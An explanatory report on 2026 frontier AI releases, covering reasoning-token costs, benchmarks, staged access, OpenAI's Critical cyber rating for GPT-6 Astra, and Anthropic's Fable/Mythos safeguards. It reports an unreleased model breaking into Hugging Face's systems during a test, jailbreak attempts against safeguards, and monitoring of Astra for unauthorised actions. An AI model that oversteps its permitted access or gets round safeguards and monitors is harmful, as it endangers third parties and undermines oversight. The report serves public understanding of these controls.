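# How frontier AI models are released, and what supports the claims made about their capabilities

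## What is a reasoning model, and what does its release consist of?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies, usually called labs, train them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A lab releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. In 2026, releases follow one another quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Each release comes with claims about what the model can do, mostly test scores, many of which the lab measured itself.

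Almost all the models this report covers are reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model that its lab has trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps cost money and take time, and the user normally does not see them.

### One request and its bill

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Developers, the outside programmers and firms that build software on a lab's model, reach the model through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends a message to the lab's computers and receives the model's reply. In the example request in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the developer names a model, sets its reasoning effort (how much it should reason) to "low" and asks for a short script that swaps the rows and columns of a table of numbers.

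The API returns each reply with a record of the tokens used. The sample record in the guide shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. Of the output tokens, 1,024 are reasoning tokens, which the model generated while working out its answer and which nobody outside OpenAI can read. The other 162 include the answer itself. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. The model page for *GPT-6 Astra*, one of OpenAI's flagship models of 2026, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request like this one would cost about six cents, including about five cents for the reasoning tokens.

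A model's reasoning also takes up space in its context window, which is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can work with at one time. The window also holds instructions, earlier conversation, documents and the results of any tools the model has used. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Long jobs exceed even a window of that size, and the software around the model must then summarise the earlier part of the session, which is called compaction.

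Developers can cap the output to control their costs, but a model may use the whole allowance on hidden reasoning tokens. The developer then pays for a reply that contains no answer, which a test would normally count as wrong. The guide demonstrates the problem with a cap of 300 tokens, which would have cut off the sample reply less than a third of the way through its reasoning. OpenAI recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when a developer first experiments with these models.

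Outsiders can learn little about the reasoning itself. The API gives its length and, on request, a summary written by a model, but the lab keeps the raw text. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the practice, OpenAI gave three reasons for it: user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. It also conceded that the decision had disadvantages. The competitive motive has since become more visible. In the current version of its guide, OpenAI explains that the API removes stored reasoning when a developer switches to another family of models mid-conversation, as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. OpenAI has made exceptions, such as publishing an abridged version of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning behind two new results on the gaps between prime numbers.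 For an ordinary test score, though, an outsider has little besides a token count and a summary to judge whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it from its training data.

### How reasoning models became the standard

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make its written reasoning more productive. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on average on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training, as expected, and also with the amount used while the model was answering. In *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, Understanding AI's reviewer found it surprisingly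 hard to write puzzles that o1 could not solve. In OpenAI's own comparison, however, people did not prefer the new model's answers on some ordinary writing tasks.

The 74% was for one answer per problem. On the same exam, o1 scored 83% when OpenAI generated 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, and 93% when it generated 1,000 and used a separate scoring function to choose among them. A reasoning model's score therefore means little unless the reader knows how much computation went into the answers.

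Two years later, reasoning is no longer optional at OpenAI. Developers using GPT-5.5 could still turn it off by setting the effort to "none". According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and the 6.2 models reject requests with that setting, so they always answer with reasoning on.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines the main terms. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success, a trial is one attempt at a task, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies the prompts, tools and memory and sets the limits. Anthropic distinguishes the harness that lets a model act from the one that runs and scores the test, but a score depends on both.

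Suppose the task is to fix a booking website that turns away customers born on 29 February. The prompt contains a description of the complaint and a request for a repair. The harness gives the model a copy of the website's code, tools for reading files, editing files and running commands, and a limit of thirty minutes. When the model stops, the grader runs three tests that reproduce the complaint and two hundred older tests that the website passed before. The attempt passes only if all 203 tests succeed. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark built from real faults in Python projects, also requires a repair to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

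Suppose the model finds the faulty date check after ten minutes, corrects one line, runs the older tests and stops, and its repair passes. With a five-minute limit, it would have failed. Without the tool for running commands, it might have introduced an error elsewhere and been unable to catch it. A correct repair could also fail if the grader checked for a specific error message that the prompt never mentioned. This last problem happens in practice. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, raised the possibility that some tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked one particular location. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model. It also describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found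 a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

The score is usually the share of tasks passed. If the model repairs 130 websites out of 200, it scores 65%. A lab can count only the first attempt or allow several. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without access to its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Software that passes its tests may still be badly written, so some benchmarks instead have people or another model judge its quality. These judgments cover more of what matters in real work, but they are harder to reproduce.

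It also matters who ran the evaluation. A first-party score comes from the lab that made the model, and a third-party score comes from anyone else, including competitors. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of evaluations of models' effects on society, classed 211 of 248 sources published after the models' release as wholly third-party and 17 as wholly first-party. The other 20 came from model providers that had tested their own models alongside those of others, and the survey counted the results for the others as third-party. By that convention, OpenAI's scores for Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, are third-party. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader and published the results beside a higher score for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison may well be fair, since OpenAI states the procedure, but OpenAI has an interest in the result.

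### The documents that make up a release

The launch post is the lab's public announcement. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and includes tables of scores against earlier and rival models, quotations from customers and evaluators, notes on safety, a price, and seventeen footnotes. Anthropic had already called its own models "the world's most advanced" for coding and knowledge work in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Neither lab defines its phrase in a way that anyone could test. In OpenAI's own table, GPT-6 Astra scores lower than Claude Fable 5.1 (61.2 points against 65.7) on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently.

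A launch post is good evidence of what the lab claims and on what terms it offers the model, but weaker evidence of how the model compares with others, because the lab chose the tests. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counted one of the two new models ahead on 13 of the 15 rows in Anthropic's comparison, but noted that several rows had no score for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon. A lab's admissions of weakness deserve more trust than its favorable claims, because it has a commercial reason to leave them out. For example, OpenAI wrote in the Astra post that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

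The system card is a longer report on evaluations, risks and safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on one such document, goes through chapters on biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of models acting on their own, and a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. A system card is useful largely because it includes detail that would spoil a launch post. Franzen used the card for Fable 5.2 to find the average cost of a task on a coding benchmark, $6.72 at one effort setting, and a warning that labs had used different tasks for one of the cybersecurity tests, so those results are only loosely comparable. A system card can also show how the lab reached its conclusions and give critics something specific to dispute, as Mowshowitz often does. But the lab still writes the document and decides what to include, including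 any outside reports.

The model page is, for its purpose, the most dependable of these documents. The page for GPT-6 Astra lists the price, the context window, the date at which the model's knowledge ends (30 April 2026), the tools it supports, and the number of requests a developer may send per minute, which ranges from 5,000 on the lowest tier to 15,000 on the highest. It also lists a surcharge that a reader of the launch post could miss, which doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. A developer can check most of this by using the model and reading the bill, but none of it shows how good the model's answers are. Labs often add a guide to moving software over from an older model, such as OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

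A release also includes an API name, a short string such as `gpt-6-astra` or `claude-fable-5-2` that a developer puts in a request. The API name does more than any other part of a release to make the claims checkable, because anyone with access and a budget can run their own tests. However, it doesn't establish whether the model behind the name behaves exactly like the one in the lab's tables. Names can also mislead by making one model look like two. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos.

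Most launches also quote early customers. For Fable 5, Anthropic relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. Such accounts describe real work on a scale that few benchmarks attempt, and a named firm has put its reputation behind them. But they are anecdotes chosen by the lab, and readers do not learn how many other testers there were or what the disappointed ones thought. The people quoted can also have ties to the lab or its model. In OpenAI's post, Cognition's head of research praises GPT-6 Astra. Cognition sells a coding agent that runs on the model, and it also produces FrontierCode, one of the benchmarks in the post's tables.

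Releases have recently begun to include more than these documents. Fable 5.1 came with lower costs for some users, adjusted safety interventions and new privacy protections for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that future releases could follow this pattern, because a more intelligent model was no longer enough.

### Who reads the claims

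Developers and the firms that employ them want to know which model to pay for. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the American standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Buyers often can't decide from the top score alone. Anthropic itself recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most coding and knowledge work. Franzen suggests that engineering teams measure for themselves how long a change takes to get through review and how often a person has to redirect the model.

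Investors use the same tables to judge which lab is ahead. Those judgments quickly go out of date. Fable 5.2, for example, came out less than two weeks after Gemini 4 Carbon.

Regulators can treat a high score as a reason to restrict a model. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that earlier Fable and Mythos models were pulled because of government directives. Officials also have reason to want results that don't come from the labs. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen before, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* links it to policymakers' growing emphasis on independent testing before deployment.

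Forecasters, who try to estimate how fast AI is improving, care more about the trend across models than about any single model. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. Once models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, forecasters have to switch to another benchmark, whose percentages aren't comparable with the old ones. In 2024, OpenAI said two popular mathematics benchmarks were already too easy to separate the best models, and it now reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the much harder FrontierMath Tier 4.

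## Who gets access to a new model, when and on what terms?

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but most customers could not use it that day. A limited set of organisations had it first, and paying subscribers got it over the following days. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced hacking work. Labs now release their strongest models in stages, partly because computing power is short and partly because they think the models would be dangerous in some hands. The stages also determine how soon outsiders can test a lab's claims.

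### The threshold that delayed GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and requires stronger safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High" for cybersecurity. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

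On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Astra having Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

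OpenAI was also cautious because a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August. It also added monitoring, which needed roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

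OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and gave its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Familiarity may have inflated Astra's first score, although the newer flaws may also have been harder. In expert-led assessments, which were closer to the framework's definition, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also found a way to give an ordinary account full control of a hardened operating system.

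OpenAI released the model two days later. It can release a model rated Critical if it first judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, so the rating mostly changed what ordinary customers received. The standard version of Astra will review code for security problems and write patches, but it refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates an attack. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still get past the model, OpenAI also runs filters outside it. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

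OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions by the model itself. This monitoring covers every external use of Astra with tools and uses significant computing power, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). If the monitor raises an alarm in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that false alarms can interrupt work that has no obvious connection with security, including long-running agent tasks.

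Capability thresholds are voluntary, and the lab applies them to itself. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework while applying it, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. Even so, the Astra episode is reasonable evidence that a threshold can affect a lab's behaviour, because OpenAI delayed a flagship model and expensive research for several weeks.

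### The rollout in September

OpenAI sells its models directly and through larger technology companies. Microsoft offered GPT-6 Astra on Foundry, its platform for running AI models, and GitHub (2026) added it to the coding assistant Copilot. Amazon offered it to cloud customers on a similar platform, Bedrock, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

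| Date (2026) | Who got access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations | Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme |
| 3 September | First customers in Microsoft's Limited Access Program | More participants over the following days |
| 4 September | Copilot Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise users | Gradual rollout |
| 4 September | ChatGPT Plus subscribers | Gradual rollout, and only in two parts of ChatGPT |
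| 8 September | Amazon Bedrock customers | General availability |
| By the week of 7 September | Developers using OpenAI's own API | Standard API terms |
| During the rollout | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Off until an administrator enables it |

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for approved cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identified its members as the first recipients of Astra. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates Daybreak's two access tiers to 7 August, the same day as the announcement about Astra. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models for jobs such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and provides models trained specifically for security, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, for authorised break-in tests and for confirming that an attack works. Amazon made both tiers available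 to eligible customers of its Bedrock cloud service on 11 August.

Members did not immediately get a less restricted Astra. OpenAI first let a small group of alpha testers use it for advanced cyber work, and said that Daybreak Blue would follow. On 29 September, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI added a more indirect route. Customers can have Daybreak Blue models scan their code through a service called Codex Security Cloud, but they can't use those models for anything else.

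Ordinary subscribers had trouble finding the model. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that Plus subscribers got Astra in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, which is for programming. The normal chat window offered it only on more expensive plans, with a limit of 50 messages a week on the $100-a-month plan and 200 on the $200 plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the rollout "messy". OpenAI gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they had waited since 3 September, but buying credits did not give anyone earlier access. A spokesperson said that Astra was a very large model and computing capacity was limited, so the staged rollout can't have been purely a safety measure.

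Within companies, access also depended on administrators. OpenAI left Astra off in ChatGPT Enterprise until an administrator turned it on, whereas GitHub enabled new models by default unless an administrator had objected. A company with both products could have had Astra in its programmers' editors before anyone had approved it for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, administrators also had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September, so the setting looks more like a normal control for large customers than a special precaution for Astra.

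People on ChatGPT's free plan did not get access at launch. On 8 October, OpenAI began giving them GPT-6 Luna, another model in the same family.

### One underlying model, sold as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's initial restriction lasted much longer. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, it released a successor in two versions: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to approved organisations.

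The main difference is the classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. This switch is called a safeguard fallback. Anthropic reported that fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At launch, however, most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist paying for Fable 5 could rarely get its help with biology.

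Anthropic uses verification to decide which of these safeguards to remove. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add more organisations in consultation with the US government. It also planned a separate programme for selected life scientists, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. This is more precise than giving every trusted customer the same access, because a vaccine researcher does not need help breaking into computer systems.

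For most users, a fallback to another model is more convenient than OpenAI's approach of refusing the request or stopping the task. But it makes test scores harder to interpret, since one benchmark run can contain answers from two models.

Anthropic's evidence that the safeguards worked was good but incomplete. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, which is a method that defeats a model's safeguards generally. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message cyber requests, even when they used 30 publicly known tricks. Sustained attacks are a harder test, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a short testing period. Anthropic acknowledged that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks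 completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for it to notice.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version, Fable, in less than three months. Anthropic said the safeguards had improved, but admitted that it had made them overly broad so that it could release Fable as soon as possible.

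### The suspension of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national (Fortune, 2026). The order also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

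Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. It argued that the scope of the order left it no choice. This is plausible, because the lab has no easy way to check the citizenship of everyone who uses its models through its own apps and those of other companies. Opus 4.8 and the other less powerful Claude models remained available.

According to Anthropic, the government was apparently concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, including those on finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that a US official had confirmed the directive itself, and described it as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was proportionate without the government's evidence.

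Anthropic later redeployed both models. Its page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the return of Fable 5 before the 1 September launch of Fable 5.1, so Fable 5 was suspended for less than twelve weeks. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic changed its biology safeguards to block far fewer harmless requests. It kept the two-version arrangement for 5.2 in November.

The episode showed that developers can lose access to a hosted model overnight, even when the lab wants to keep selling it. A product built on Fable 5 would have needed a second model ready within days of the launch. It also showed that a single government order could remove a model from the market, as long as the lab still controlled every copy.

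### When a lab publishes the weights

A lab loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. People with suitable computers can then run it without an account or a monthly limit. The Chinese lab Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API and published the weights some days later. Until then, it could have responded to a serious problem by changing its filters or withdrawing the model, but afterwards it could do so only on its own service.

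Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. A government can order companies to stop hosting the model, but it can't remove copies from private machines or from countries that ignore the order. The lab has no usage logs to check for misuse. Users can run the model without any external classifier, and they can train it further so that it refuses fewer requests. Any protection meant to last must therefore come from what the model is unable to do, and the lab has to establish that before publishing the weights.

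Restricting who can download a model's weights may achieve little. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy for anyone to download. Meta openly published the weights of later Llama models. Google publishes weights for its smaller Gemma models but keeps its main Gemini models on its own servers, where it can restrict or withdraw them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

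Honest users benefit from the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. A developer who has the weights will not have access suspended overnight or the model changed without notice, and can process confidential documents without sending them to anyone. Researchers can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, whereas with a hosted model they depend on the lab to keep the old version available.

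### Prices, speed and stored data

At launch, Anthropic charged API customers $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million tokens of output on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much. OpenAI later chose the same prices for Astra. The list price alone does not determine what a job will cost.

Suppose a developer sends Astra 200,000 tokens of documents and gets 20,000 tokens back, including the reasoning. The job costs $3 at the standard rate. Fast mode, which is up to twice as fast, costs $6. Batch and flex processing, for work that can wait, cost half the standard price according to the reseller APIYI, or $1.50 here. Microsoft charges 10% more to keep the processing in the United States, which brings the standard price to $3.30. If the documents grow to 300,000 tokens, the long-context surcharge applies and the standard price rises from $3 to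 $7.50, an increase of 150% for 50% more input.

Caching can matter even more for agents, because an agent often sends the same instructions and history again at every step. Microsoft lists prices of $12.50 per million tokens to store such text and $1 per million to reuse it. Fifty requests that each repeat the same 200,000 tokens would cost $100 in input without caching and about $12 with it, provided the stored text stays available throughout.

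Prices also change after launch. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after releasing it. A comparison of cost per task can therefore go out of date even if its scores are still correct.

Subscribers don't see a price per token, but companies limit their access in other ways. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would need usage credits until the company had enough capacity. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan that included Ultrafast, an even faster version of Astra. Subscribers on cheaper Pro plans could not get it by buying credits. Developers who use the API instead face limits on requests per minute, which restrict how many customers they can serve at once.

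Data terms can rule out a model regardless of its price. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms, to detect attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. It says that it will not train models on the data, that it logs any staff access and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. OpenAI instead allows eligible API customers to use Astra with zero data retention, and has been testing a system that is supposed to monitor for safety while preserving privacy. A law firm or hospital that has promised its clients not to let others store their records might have to choose Astra for that reason alone.

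### The dispute over staged access

The best argument for releasing a model in stages is that defenders need time. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who maintain software and those who want to attack it, and maintainers have to write, test and distribute a patch before anyone is safer. Anthropic's partners had about two months with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 went on general sale, and Anthropic says they used the models to secure critically important software. The argument is much weaker for Astra's general rollout, because GitHub began offering the model one day after the first organisations received it, too soon for them to repair much. OpenAI's more useful precaution was to withhold the advanced cyber functions from ordinary accounts.

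A small first group also lets a lab watch how people use a model before it has millions of users. Tests before launch can't reproduce everything customers will try, and they are bad at predicting how often a safeguard will interrupt legitimate work. If the lab waits long enough to learn from the first users, it can adjust its filters or stop the rollout. This reason for starting small applies to accidents as well as attacks, and the first users don't need to be security experts.

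The value of a head start also depends on other labs. If a rival soon publishes the weights of an equally capable model, attackers no longer need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic. Staged release would still have given defenders some time, but they would have had to use it quickly.

However, the labs decide who counts as a defender. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may be just as important to security as a large software company or an established security firm, but is much harder to verify, especially from abroad. Until volunteers are approved, the model will refuse part of their work, while attackers look for ways around the same safeguards. Anthropic's plan to let cybersecurity organisations apply would help some of these people, but not those who belong to no organisation.

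Staged access also delays independent testing. futurework.blog's *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) assesses the announcement rather than the model, because Astra had not reached the reviewer's Microsoft account when he checked the day after launch. Many other reviewers must have been in the same position, which left the lab's own scores as the only ones available when public interest was greatest. The delay lasted only days for the standard version of Astra, but it is much longer for the restricted abilities. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra reflect the access that Daybreak Blue members get, so a developer with an ordinary account can't reproduce them.

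Labs could avoid much of this by giving independent testers access before launch and letting them publish on the same day. OpenAI promised in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. But OpenAI chose the organisations, and a tester who depends on a lab's invitation has a reason to be careful about criticising it.

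## What does the reasoning effort setting control, and what does it reveal?

The reasoning effort setting, a word such as "low" or "max" that a developer includes in each request, strongly influences how long a reasoning model reasons. Changing it from "low" to "max" on GPT-6 Astra raises the model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index from 43 to 57, but the average task takes six times as long. The setting is easy to misread because labs use the same word for different amounts of reasoning.

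### A request for more or less reasoning

The setting guides how much a model reasons without fixing the amount. In OpenAI's API, the developer chooses a level, and within it the model uses fewer tokens on simple problems and more on hard ones. A model set to "high" may therefore spend less time reasoning about a date conversion than it would about a difficult proof when set to "low". Anthropic's guide, *Effort*, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* also describes the levels as relative guidelines and doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens.

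Anthropic's effort setting affects everything the model generates, including tool calls. At lower levels, Claude combines several operations into one tool call, makes fewer calls and starts work without explaining its plan. This matters most for agents, because a model that opens fewer files before editing a program has less information to work from, however well it reasons. Anthropic warns that at low effort, its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check when working from long instructions. The length of Claude Fable 5.2's final reply hardly changes with effort, and Anthropic tells developers who want shorter replies to ask for them in the prompt.

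The cap on output tokens is a separate control. Anthropic's cap, like OpenAI's, covers the reasoning and the reply together, so a developer who raises the effort without raising the cap will get more unfinished replies. Anthropic suggests a starting cap of 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at the two highest effort levels. For programming agents that run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it suggests 128,000, the model's maximum. A tester who used the same small cap at every level could wrongly conclude that more reasoning makes a model worse.

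Some models have let developers set a token budget for reasoning alone. Google Cloud's *Thinking* gives a range of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the model can exceed the budget it is given. One code sample sets a budget of 1,024 tokens for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve a simple quadratic equation, x² + 4x + 4 = 0, and the sample output shows 886 reasoning tokens. A budget makes the highest likely bill easier to predict, but the developer has to guess how much reasoning each task needs. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google has used named levels, which let the model determine that amount, and the API returns an error if a request sets both a level and a budget.

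Higher reasoning effort makes a single attempt longer, while parallel sampling produces many attempts and then chooses among them, as in OpenAI's 64-answer runs of o1. In a single long attempt, a model can build on its earlier work, but it can also get stuck on an early mistake that a fresh attempt might avoid.

OpenAI sells a "pro" mode, which developers can combine with any effort level the model supports. It bills all the tokens that contribute to the final answer at the model's normal rate. OpenAI says only that the mode performs more model work. Outsiders can't tell from that description whether it runs parallel attempts, has the model check its own drafts, or does something else.

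Labs can also use these controls together. The article *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 outscored everyone who had taken a two-hour engineering exam that Anthropic gives to job candidates. That run combined high effort, a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens and parallel computation, so a developer who sets only the effort to "high" should not expect to reproduce the result.

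### From three levels to seven

When OpenAI introduced the setting with the API version of o1 in December 2024, it had three levels: low, medium and high. OpenAI has since added levels at both ends. GPT-5 added "minimal" in 2025, and GPT-5.1 added "none". Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* dates "xhigh" to about the time of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. In June 2026, OpenAI's guide still ended at xhigh. GPT-5.6 then added "max", which OpenAI recommends for tasks that need more exploration and checking.

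Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had low, medium, high and max effort settings. Opus 4.7 added xhigh between high and max, so "high" moved from one step below the top setting to two.

The defaults, which apply when a developer leaves the setting out, vary even more.

| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | high only | high |
| GPT-5.1 | none, low, medium, high | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | low to max | medium |
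| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, then low to max | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low to max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low to max | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | low, medium, high | high |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |

Effort settings also vary among models with published weights. Tinfoil, a company that hosts such models, states in its *Reasoning effort* documentation that OpenAI's gpt-oss models accept only low, medium and high. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, always reason on Tinfoil's service and default to max.

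A developer who compares models without setting the effort level is comparing GPT-6 Astra at medium with Fable 5.2 at high and Kimi K3.1 Pro at max, because those are their defaults. Upgrading to a newer model can also change the effort level. Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a request that doesn't specify a level runs one level lower after the upgrade. The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 was larger, because the default went from medium to no reasoning at all. A developer who got worse answers after switching might have blamed the new model when the cause was the changed setting.

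### How a lab can train a model to obey

A reasoning model ends its reasoning by generating a special marker, then writes its reply. Changing when the marker appears changes how long the model reasons. The documentation of open-weight models and a few research papers describe several ways to do this.

The crudest method requires no training to control how long the model reasons. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) forced a model to stop reasoning by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker. To make it continue, they suppressed the marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. Extending the reasoning this way raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics exam OpenAI also used for o1, from 50% to 57%. The gains eventually levelled off, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

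Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on examples with and without reasoning, each labelled by a flag in the prompt, so the models learned to reason or answer directly depending on the flag. Developers can also set a limit on the amount of reasoning. When the model reaches it, the software stops the reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. Alibaba says the models could answer from partial reasoning without being specifically trained to, apparently because they had already learned to answer after either a lot of reasoning or none. DeepSeek also combined both modes in a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025), and developers switch between them by changing the format of the prompt.

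Reinforcement learning allows finer control over the length of reasoning, but the lab has to include length in the reward. If it rewards only correct answers, reasoning tends to get longer. DeepSeek observed this with R1-Zero, whose average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training.

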